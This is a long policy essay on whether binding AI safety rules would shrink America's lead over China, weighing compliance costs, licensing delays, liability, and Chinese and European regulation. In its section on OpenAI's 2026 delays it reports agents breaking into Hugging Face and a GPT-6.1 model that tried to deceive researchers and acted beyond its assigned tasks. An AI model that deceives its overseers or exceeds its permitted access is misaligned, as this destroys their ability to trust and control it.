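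Astral Codex Ten answers that China wants self-sufficiency anyway and can buy American chips while it learns to make its own. It also sees no good evidence that Chinese models use computing power more efficiently. And people who want to keep the lead small to avoid alarming China can hardly object that safety rules might shrink it.

The reply about dependence makes the two positions compatible. Someone could believe that selling chips shortens America's lead by a few months now but preserves a larger advantage later. That person would agree with supporters of safety rules that some benefits justify a shorter lead, but disagree about which ones.

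Recent events partly support both sides. Moonshot and Z.ai still needed American chips four years after the controls began, so the controls had not yet pushed China into replacing those chips. The companies' dependence also gave the November rule its force. But Washington could use that leverage only by restricting supply, which the advocates of sales had opposed.

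## How much do binding rules slow developers down?

Test scores for rival models are too rough to reveal a delay of a few weeks, so an estimate of h, the number of months a rule delays American developers, has to start from the work the rule requires. People on both sides have tended to skip that step. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to override state rules on frontier models because their costs "would outweigh any local benefits". He quantified neither. Earlier that year, eight state legislators and Gary Marcus had complained that Thierer and a co-author "don't even bother to estimate" the costs of regulation (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*). The legislators and Marcus called those costs "relatively modest" but didn't estimate them either.

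### Transparency and testing duties

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate the cost of binding rules. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries, he supposed that a large developer would pay $25 million for similar work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories then told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 per cent. He allowed perhaps another 1 per cent for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

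On these figures, if America can train a model ten times as big as China's best, a 2 per cent rise in costs would reduce that to a model about 9.8 times as big.

Most of the 1 per cent comes from the informal advice, which raised Alexander's own estimate at least tenfold. He doesn't say how many people he asked, or whether they worked on safety and might have wanted the number to be small. Delay is also hard to express in money, because hiring more testers may not shorten a test that takes three weeks.

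The percentage is low partly because the training run is expensive. The same $25 million would be 2.5 per cent of a $1 billion run and 25 per cent of a $100 million run. The revenue tests in the three state laws exempt most developers with $100 million runs from the main duties.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses government estimates for two related kinds of rule. In 2024, under President Biden's AI order, the Commerce Department proposed a rule, never put into effect, that would have required developers of the largest models to report regularly on their training, tests and security. The department estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that no more than about 15 companies would qualify. That is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time. At the $500,000 a year that the fictional Larkspur pays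 its staff, the reports would cost it about $80,000. Agencies have a motive to underestimate how long their forms take, but even ten times that cost would be trivial for Larkspur.

The second, far larger estimate came from California's privacy agency, which put the first-year cost of its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and security audits at about $3.5 billion. Rinehart had such sums in mind when he warned of a burden in the billions. But the agency expected more than 50,000 businesses to share that cost, at an average of less than $70,000 each. Most of them use AI or personal data and do not build frontier models.

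A dispute in Europe in 2021 shows how such numbers can mislead. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, calculated that the proposed AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. Its estimate relied on a compliance cost of 17 per cent, taken from a study for the European Commission. Researchers who had worked on that study objected that 17 per cent was the cost for a company that had previously done none of the required work. The figure also applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small share of the market.

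Developers have been subject to California's SB 53 since January 2026 but have published little about what it costs them. OpenAI (2026) explained in May how it meets the California law and the EU's code of practice, using parts of its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities first published in 2023. Reusing an old policy to satisfy two governments seems inexpensive. An analyst for the Chamber of Progress had predicted "a compliance minefield without clear standards", according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. If the analyst was right, the burden would mostly be lawyers' time and extra caution, which companies rarely disclose. Still, no large developer seems to have blamed SB 53 for delaying a model.

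### Converting money into time

The size premise concerns time, so the 2 per cent has to become days. Suppose that ten times as much computing power is worth a lead of 12 months. A hundred times as much would then be worth 24 months, because each multiplication by ten adds another 12. A logarithm counts those multiplications. If T is the lead that an advantage of R times provides, and x is the extra cost as a fraction, then:

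time lost = T × log(1 + x) ÷ log(R)

A 2 per cent cost shortens a tenfold lead in computing power by 0.86 per cent, because the base-10 logarithm of 1.02 is 0.0086. That is 3 days if the lead is 12 months and 6 days if it is 24. A developer would have to bear 35 such costs, compounded, before its budget bought half as much computing power.

The first row below uses Alexander's exchange rate between computing power and time. The second keeps the tenfold advantage but uses the lag of four to eight months that testers measured in mid-2026. The third uses the same lag but a twofold advantage, on the assumption that chip sales have reduced it.

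| Assumed value of the advantage | 2% cost | 10% cost | 20% cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold is worth 12 to 24 months | 3 to 6 days | 15 to 30 days | 29 to 58 days |
| Tenfold is worth 4 to 8 months | 1 to 2 days | 5 to 10 days | 10 to 19 days |
| Twofold is worth 4 to 8 months | 3 to 7 days | 17 to 33 days | 32 to 64 days |

Larkspur spends about $4 billion a year on AI development. Its transparency staff, auditor and verifier would cost $25 million a year, or 0.6 per cent of that spending. At Alexander's rate, it would lose one or two days. This estimate assumes that Larkspur trains a smaller model to save the money. If it paid from its profits instead, it might lose no time.

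A reasonable defender of the China argument would worry that the costs of successive rules compound. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that the true cost is 10 per cent and that ten similar burdens follow. By the same formula, these would together make training 2.6 times as expensive, reduce a tenfold advantage to less than fourfold, and delay developers by five to ten months, which could erase the whole measured lead. Someone who expects nine more rules could reasonably oppose the first on this basis, though no American legislature has come close to passing ten.

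### OpenAI's delays in 2026

The strongest evidence that safety work can slow frontier research comes from measures OpenAI imposed on itself. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited service, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

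On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Its own framework then required it to slow development until the right safeguards were ready, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of other work were still on hold.

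OpenAI also began to monitor many more of its models' actions during training and testing. It estimated that this added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored activity. A developer that had to monitor everything it did would lose 29 to 58 days at Alexander's rate, as shown in the last column of the table. OpenAI's loss should be smaller, because the requirement does not cover all its work.

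A permanent overhead of this kind causes a delay that does not grow over time. A developer that always has a sixth less computing power reaches each new level of ability about the same number of days late, as long as its computing power keeps growing at the same rate.

The effect on releases was modest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating on 1 September, and the company launched GPT-6 Astra early that month. Outsiders cannot calculate the exact delay because OpenAI had not announced a release date, but the launch came only about a month after the first warning.

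OpenAI then cancelled a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model had tried to deceive them and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited less than two months longer for an improved model.

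A law requiring every American developer to adopt similar safeguards could plausibly cause a delay of several weeks, which is a noticeable part of a four-month lead. Because the law would bind all of them at once, the delay could shrink the American lead in a way that OpenAI's pause did not have to, since Anthropic and Google could keep working during it.

Yet a law that required what OpenAI was already doing would not have slowed OpenAI any further, only less careful developers. OpenAI might also have avoided part of the disruption if it had built the safeguards before its agents attacked another company. When Anthropic withdrew its own commitment to pause in February, it argued, in a passage Axios quotes, that a careful developer that stopped alone could leave the world less safe. A binding rule solves that problem among American companies, but not between them and Chinese ones.

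### Approval before release

Licensing makes developers wait for approval, so the delay can be counted directly rather than estimated from compliance costs. A 90-day review would use up about 40 to 75 per cent of a four-to-eight-month lead over China, but only if the lead is measured by released models, because research would continue during the review. The lack of customer feedback might slow later work a little.

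There is no record of how long an American AI licence would take to obtain. Axios found that even the voluntary federal review was unclear when officials briefed selected companies in August 2026, and that the companies still did not know how long it would last.

Approvals of high-risk medical devices offer a rough comparison. In a 2017 paper, the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first device of a new kind spent about 34 per cent longer in American review than the second, or roughly seven months. Regulators had to work out what to ask about the first device, and its competitors then benefited from the answers. A similar process would hurt frontier developers, because their models are nearly always the first of their kind. A foreign rival that does not sell in America would not have to wait.

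Waiting for a review could delay a release more than the review itself. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and two smaller GPT-6 models later that month, and it had hoped to launch GPT-6.1 in October. Suppose a licensing office had received Astra in early September and reviewed one release at a time for 90 days each, counting the two smaller models as one release. It would have reached a decision on GPT-6.1 in June 2027, about eight months after the planned launch. With enough staff to review the releases in parallel, the office would have delayed each by 90 days. How much a licensing law slows developers may therefore depend as much on the agency's budget as on the length of the review.

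### Liability

The cost of liability is harder to estimate because the main expenses may never arise. Larkspur's expected loss of $2 million a year came from two invented numbers. Nobody can check such numbers against past cases, since no court has yet ordered an AI developer to pay for a catastrophe.

A developer would normally insure against a rare loss by paying a yearly premium. If an insurer charged Larkspur ten times the expected loss, the premium would be $20 million, or 0.5 per cent of its annual spending on AI development. But insurers also need past cases to set a premium. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies. A developer that cannot buy cover must keep enough money to pay a judgment itself, or take fewer risks.

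Research on other industries suggests that the amount of liability matters more than whether it exists. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers in a 1993 paper, using what they paid for product liability insurance as a measure of their liability risk. Companies with higher liability costs did more research at low and moderate levels, presumably to make their products safer, but less at very high levels. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 per cent.

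Opponents of liability have better evidence in a 2022 study of medical implants by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo. Around 1990 a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material worth very little. DuPont won most of the cases, at great expense, and then restricted sales to implant makers, as did other suppliers. Patents for implants fell by about a third compared with patents for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting did not fall noticeably.

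The developer of an open-weight model is in a position like DuPont's. It earns nothing from most of the people who build on its model, but if somebody sues, it may have more money to pay damages than they do. If that risk led it to stop publishing its models, American start-ups might turn to Chinese ones. This is a stronger argument about China than the warnings about start-ups moving to Texas.

Congress dealt with the medical implant problem in 1998 by protecting raw material suppliers from most claims while leaving implant manufacturers liable. A legislature could similarly protect developers who publish a model with reasonable care. It could not copy the 1998 law exactly, because the model itself may be the most dangerous part of an AI product.

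### Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Economists' studies of it are probably the best statistical evidence that digital rules can seriously damage business.

- Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. In their 2018 working paper, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent relative to America, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent.
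- Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found in 2022 that the law had led about a third of the apps to disappear, and that new arrivals fell by half.
- Mert Demirer and three colleagues used records from a large cloud provider in a 2024 paper. Two years after the law took effect, European companies stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American ones and did 15 per cent less computing.

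These effects are much larger than one would expect from a cost of 1 or 2 per cent. The law threatened fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, and many small companies were unsure what it required. A cautious founder or investor could avoid the risk by not starting or funding a company. An estimate like Alexander's, which adds up the costs of the companies that remain, would leave out those that were never started or funded.

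The investment comparison may count the same money twice, because any money that investors moved from Europe to America lowered the European total and raised the American one. The investment study also covered only the first few months, when confusion was greatest. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, though the four economists argue that nobody can tell beforehand which small app will succeed.

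The larger difficulty is applying these results to frontier rules. The GDPR covers nearly every business that handles Europeans' personal data, while SB 53's main duties apply to a handful of very large developers. The effect of regulation seems to depend heavily on company size. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated in 2022 that companies exposed to the GDPR lost about 8 per cent of their profits, with small technology companies losing more and the largest showing no clear loss. That supports Thierer's particular concern about small firms facing confusing requirements, and it is a good reason to exempt them, as the state laws mostly do. It is weaker evidence that a publishing duty would slow OpenAI or Google.

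### Products withheld from Europe

Users in the EU have often had to wait for AI products.

| Product | First wide release | Release in the EU | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Nearly four months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | Ten months |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | Four weeks |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Five months |
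| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Nearly three months |

Meta went further and barred companies based in the EU from using the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024.

Companies did not always explain the waits. Bard was late because Ireland's privacy regulator had asked Google for more information, and Apple blamed its delay on the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. All the products in the table reached Europe before the AI Act's duties on models began. Existing privacy and competition law is a more likely cause of the delays than the Act, though some companies may have been preparing for its duties.

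The developers had already finished these products, so the waits do not measure delays to research. A defender of the China argument can fairly object that the same rules would cost companies more if they delayed releases in America, because the companies would lose months of sales in their largest market.

Thierer claims more broadly that Europe's approach "devastated the European digital economy". Anu Bradford rejected this view in a 2024 law review article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*. She accepts that some rules are costly, but gives more weight to Europe's other weaknesses, such as shallow capital markets and a failure to attract foreign talent. Foreign talent does seem to matter, since the National Foundation for American Policy reported in 2022 that immigrants had founded or co-founded 55 per cent of American start-ups worth at least $1 billion.

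The success of American companies in Europe supports Bradford's argument. They dominate its markets for search, social media and cloud services, and European rules cannot easily explain why they beat local companies, since the rules apply to both. The timing also supports her argument, because Google and Facebook were founded long before the GDPR, although Europe had a weaker privacy law from 1995.

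Her argument is compatible with the studies of apps and investment, because a law can cut venture deals by a sixth and still not be the reason Europe has no Google. People who cite Europe as a warning have good evidence that badly drafted rules hurt small companies, but much weaker evidence that such rules decide which continent leads.

### Environmental rules

Environmental economists have studied a similar question for much longer, because manufacturers also warned that strict rules would make them lose business to foreign competitors. In a 2002 paper, Michael Greenstone compared American counties that failed federal air quality standards, where factories faced stricter rules, with counties that met the standards. He estimated that over 15 years, polluting industries in the counties with stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output relative to those in the other counties.

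That is a serious loss, but the national loss was smaller because some of the work moved to other American counties. In 2012 Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson estimated that the rules had made the factories that stayed open about 4.8 per cent less productive. If a rule made frontier developers' computing budgets less productive by the same percentage, it would delay them by one to two weeks at Alexander's rate.

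In 2017, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the research on how environmental rules affect trade and competitiveness. They found that stricter rules somewhat reduced trade, jobs and productivity in heavily polluting industries, at least in the short run. But the effects were small compared with other influences on where companies produce, such as wages, transport and distance to customers. The rules also encouraged inventions that reduced pollution, though the benefits to companies usually didn't cover their costs.

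Factories are an imperfect guide to AI because a developer that falls a few weeks behind may lose users who can switch in a minute, while a cement works that becomes 5 per cent less productive may keep its local customers. The accuracy of past forecasts of regulatory costs is perhaps a better guide. In a 2000 paper, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared predicted and actual costs for more than two dozen environmental and safety rules. They found that regulators had overestimated the total cost more often than underestimated it, partly because companies found cheaper ways to comply once they had to. AI developers may also cut the cost of compliance by using their own models, which can already draft reports and monitor other models. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

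## Are Chinese developers free of comparable rules?

Eric Schmidt said in 2023 that regulation would not slow China. That same year, China began requiring companies to register chatbots with the government before releasing them to the public, which no American law has required. Helen Toner and her co-authors had already pointed to China's tighter rules in *Foreign Affairs* when the registration requirement was still a draft.

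The argument from competition with China is that binding rules slow developers down. A month spent proving that a chatbot won't insult the Communist Party delays a developer as much as a month spent checking whether it can help someone build a weapon. The purpose of the rules does matter when judging whether China protects anyone from catastrophic risks.

### How a chatbot gets its number

China's Interim Measures for generative AI came into force on 15 August 2023, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal tools.

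A company must train its model on data from lawful sources, respect copyright and get consent to use personal information. It is responsible for the model's output, which must uphold "core socialist values" and must not, for example, encourage people to overthrow the state.

The company then tests the model against detailed requirements that a national standards committee published in February 2024. They list 31 risks, starting with political ones, and the company needs at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

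Next the company files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It must also file its algorithm separately with the CAC's central office, a "dual filing" requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cybersecurity 2026*. An app that merely calls another developer's registered model needs only local registration. After approval, the company must display the model's name and number to users, according to Digital Policy Alert.

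In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records from these registries and found that approval typically takes two to five months. A company can apply only after it finishes the model. If Larkspur, the fictional American company, had to wait that long to release the model it planned for 1 March, it would launch between 1 May and 1 August and lose roughly $250 million to $625 million in revenue.

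### Additions since 2025, and the missing AI law

Since 1 September 2025, companies have also had to mark AI-generated content with both a label people can notice and information hidden in the file. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links a rise in enforcement during 2026 to these labelling rules.

Lawmakers also added a clause on AI, in force since January 2026, to the Cybersecurity Law, but it created no new binding duties, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The rules for AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or partner, do impose binding duties. Providers must carry out a security assessment when they launch the service, make major technical changes, or reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the University of Cologne. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports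 that regulators softened several duties in the final version but banned virtual partners for minors.

China's courts have begun to settle when AI providers are liable. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion in which the Supreme People's Court decided that a generative AI provider is liable only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that providers of more autonomous systems owe more care. This resembles the "reasonable care" standard in California's SB 1047, so Chinese developers face a form of the liability that American opponents of that bill feared.

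China still has no general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. Legal scholars have kept writing model laws, and a third group, at Nanjing University, published one in 2026. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, but a finished bill does not seem close.

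### Which rules does China enforce?

The CAC enforces its rules on content and labelling. It reported in June 2025 that a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. Later that year it acted against missing labels and against sellers who used AI to impersonate public figures in live broadcasts, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. Mills reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) that the CAC also sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules. Both belong to ByteDance, one of China's largest AI developers.

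China addresses catastrophic risks mostly in guidance. The 31 risks listed in the testing requirements include neither an AI escaping human control nor one helping to make a biological weapon. China first described a future loss of control in a safety framework of September 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The second edition, published a year later, recommended more than 30 measures to developers and users, such as keeping the ability to restore an earlier version of a model (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). A third edition in September 2026 extended the advice to AI agents and open-source models. No Chinese regulator appears to have punished a company for ignoring any of the three editions.

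Guidelines for AI agents, issued in May 2026, are more specific. They tell developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and they list "operational loss of control" as a risk.

Ethics review is probably the closest China comes to a binding check on frontier research. Since December 2023, institutions doing sensitive research have needed approval from an ethics committee, and some projects also need a second review by outside experts. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* includes among these projects systems that can mobilize the public and highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that endanger safety or health. But the committee often belongs to the institution doing the research, and there is no public sign that a committee has stopped a frontier model.

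Beijing's interest in these risks has been growing. A state-affiliated think tank had rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". The same month, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* on a state-led effort to build safety tests for large models. By September the regulator was warning about both loss of control and AI's use in biology, according to *AI Safety in China*. For now, however, California's SB 53 binds large developers more tightly on catastrophic risk than anything China enforces, because it requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it.

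### Registration compared with a licence

Chinese registration is a form of prior approval, because a company that fails it cannot legally offer its service to the public. It differs in several ways from both the licence Sam Altman proposed in 2023 and the prior approval he called disastrous in 2025.

| | Registration in China | Altman's 2023 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Chatbots and similar services open to the public in mainland China | The most capable models |
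| Main purpose of the tests | Keeping out political and other banned content | Finding dangerous abilities, such as self-copying |
| Outside auditors | Optional | Required |
| New versions of a model | Usually no new entry in the registry | Probably a new test for each |
| Research and internal use | Not covered | Not settled |
| Usual wait | Two to five months | Never specified |

The largest difference is in how the rules treat new versions. Qian explains that the registry lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. A separate filing for content-generating algorithms was supposed to track updates, but only a few developers refiled, in 2022 and 2023. If a company released a new version every six months for three years and needed a licence for each one that took 90 days to get, all six releases would be delayed. Chinese registration might delay the first by five months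 and the rest hardly at all. If America had copied the Chinese system in 2023, OpenAI would probably have registered ChatGPT once and released GPT-6 Astra without another wait.

The first registration could delay a product. Baidu showed its Ernie chatbot to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Ernie also needed work during those five and a half months, so regulation may explain only part of the delay. An employee of another AI company told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed its first review without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months.

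Registrations have grown quickly since then. The CAC had registered 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in China Daily. It added 446 in 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026), and the total reached 796 by the end of February 2026. The system evidently doesn't stop most determined companies, but these totals leave out those that applied unsuccessfully or never applied.

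Local officials have reasons to help applicants register their models. Qian found dozens of cities that pay companies for registering a model, usually between $71,500 and $715,000. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the capital's 200 or more registered models as an achievement.

No study seems to have measured whether registration slowed China's frontier developers, but the state's chip policy reportedly slowed one of them. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors, and that technical problems with them had delayed the model. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. If the report is right, a policy meant to make China more self-reliant delayed one of its best laboratories more than any safety rule is known to have done.

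### Does China's progress show that rules are harmless?

Supporters of regulation can point out that Chinese companies have needed approval before launch since 2023 and were still only four to eight months behind the American frontier in mid-2026. This is a good answer to the claim that every approval process is disastrous.

Chinese developers' progress doesn't show that requiring approval causes no delay, because they might have caught up sooner without it. They were also short of advanced chips. A company already waiting for chips may lose little time by waiting for a regulator too, but an American company with more chips could lose more. A developer that learns from other companies' models also has an easier task than the leading developer.

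Opponents of American regulation can reply that China's rules serve political control and do not restrict the important research. The Interim Measures partly support this reply. A draft from April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version calls for companies to take steps to improve accuracy. The final version also added the exemption for research and dropped the draft's specific fines. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, quotes the final text's commitment to "equal emphasis on development and security".

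Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, has argued that Chinese regulators are lenient towards AI companies because the government wants the industry to grow. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) likewise describes a system that looks centralized but leaves much to local competition. There is less evidence that regulators favour particular companies. The sanctions on ByteDance's apps count against that idea, though a labelling penalty is minor for such a large company.

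The Chinese state can also do more to companies than its written rules suggest. In November 2020, regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. An AI company in Hangzhou may face few formal limits on research and still worry about an order it can't challenge. Estimates of how long registration takes don't include this risk.

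The opponents are mostly right about frontier research, because China's enforced rules barely apply to it. When an established developer releases a new version, registration probably adds almost no time, and so almost nothing to c. That supports the asymmetry premise against a licence that delays every new American model. It gives little support to the case against SB 53, because a publishing duty also takes American developers very little time.

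### Is China racing at all?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge University, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this passage and largely agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about a race to superintelligence and lasting world dominance, so Chinese and American companies could still compete fiercely for customers even if he is right.

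Rendall and colleagues find little sign in China of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also note that much of the lobbying about a race comes from technology companies, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. The companies' self-interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make those claims false.

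The registry fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's view fairly well. Qian found that private companies dominate it and that most leading developers pursue commercial products such as virtual presenters for online shopping. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 also focuses on getting people and businesses to use AI, with a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027. However, the registry excludes military and internal research, so a secret programme would not appear in it.

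The evidence against him starts with the state's goals. China's 2017 AI development plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Morrison Foerster lists the plan as non-mandatory guidance, and it doesn't mention a race to superintelligence, but it shows that Beijing already wanted to lead in AI before ChatGPT existed.

Statements by Chinese company leaders are harder for him to explain. The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot have both described artificial general intelligence as a long-term aim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made it his company's primary objective. Wu went further in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. These men were speaking for their companies, and ambitious goals help attract staff and investors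 in China, as they do in San Francisco. Still, these are the leaders' own statements, not American claims about them.

The argument that China lacks technology controls has also weakened. In October 2026 China proposed restrictions on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some for large models and computing clusters (Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026)). The proposal exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and published papers. It also leaves out foreign customers who use a model through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). These restrictions are much looser than nuclear secrecy, but The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply.

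The Chinese government has also shown little interest in slowing AI development. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Xi and Trump agreed that month to hold talks on superintelligence and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow development. A government can refuse to slow down because it is racing or because it suspects that the proposal is meant to keep it behind.

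On the public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh seems more right about the Chinese state than about Chinese companies. The asymmetry premise holds either way, since a company that only wants to sell cheaper coding software would still gain on its American rivals if they had to wait. Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could itself lead China to start one.

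## Would a smaller lead cost more than the rules protect?

A rule that slows American developers more than Chinese ones may still be worth having if it prevents something worse than the lost time. Most people who cite China as a reason to oppose binding rules assume that a smaller lead would be worse than what the rules would prevent. Some have given reasons, and the better reasons concern military power, global standards and the possibility that AI will speed up AI research.

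### What a lead might be worth

Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary written shortly before Trump returned to office, makes the military case. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" moves commercial technology into its armed forces, including drones, surveillance and systems that help commanders make decisions. American companies have often invented technology that the military later adapted, so a rule that slows OpenAI or Google could also slow the Pentagon.

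A smaller lead may matter little for weapons. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production. If a new drone takes years to reach the forces, a three-week delay to the model inside it hardly matters. A delay matters more for hacking and intelligence work, because an agency can use a new model on the day it arrives. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, argued in November 2026 that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

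A large lead might also keep the peace. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued in 1968 that a much stronger side doesn't need to fight and a weaker side would be foolish to try. But Rendall and colleagues point out that states have sometimes started wars because they feared a rival was about to gain decisive power, so a growing American lead could alarm China instead of deterring it.

One argument for keeping the lead is that the leading country sets the standards for how everyone else uses AI. Chuck Schumer warned in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party might "set the rules of the game for AI". If much of the world uses Chinese models, Chinese censorship and surveillance may spread with them. A government can also use a lead to negotiate global rules, but only if it wants such rules. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according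 to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The best reason to care about small losses of lead is that AI may speed up its own development. Suppose America leads China by two months when its models begin to make AI research ten times as fast. American developers could make 20 months' worth of progress at the old pace before China's models did the same. The lead would still be two months on the calendar, but the gap in ability would be ten times as wide. A rule that delayed American developers by six days during that period would set them back by 60 days' worth of progress at the old pace.

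Nobody knows whether research will speed up that much. If it does, developers will also have less time to notice that something has gone wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this risk as an argument for racing in June 2024. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because America could use part of it to make AI safe at the critical moment.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to use the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. A rule that makes developers stop and test their models also uses the lead for safety, so Aschenbrenner's argument is about when to use it. Waiting makes sense if the worst danger is still to come and someone will have the power to order a stop when it arrives. A government with no binding rules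 would have to create that power within weeks.

### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, rejects the three assumptions he finds behind the case for sacrificing regulation: that a lead would last, that rules would greatly slow development, and that sacrificing regulation would improve security on balance.

Abiri argues that AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last, and concludes that technological advantages "evaporate within months". The cost of running a model fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (small pieces of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Researchers also change jobs and countries, and 47 per cent of the best in 2022 had been undergraduates in China.

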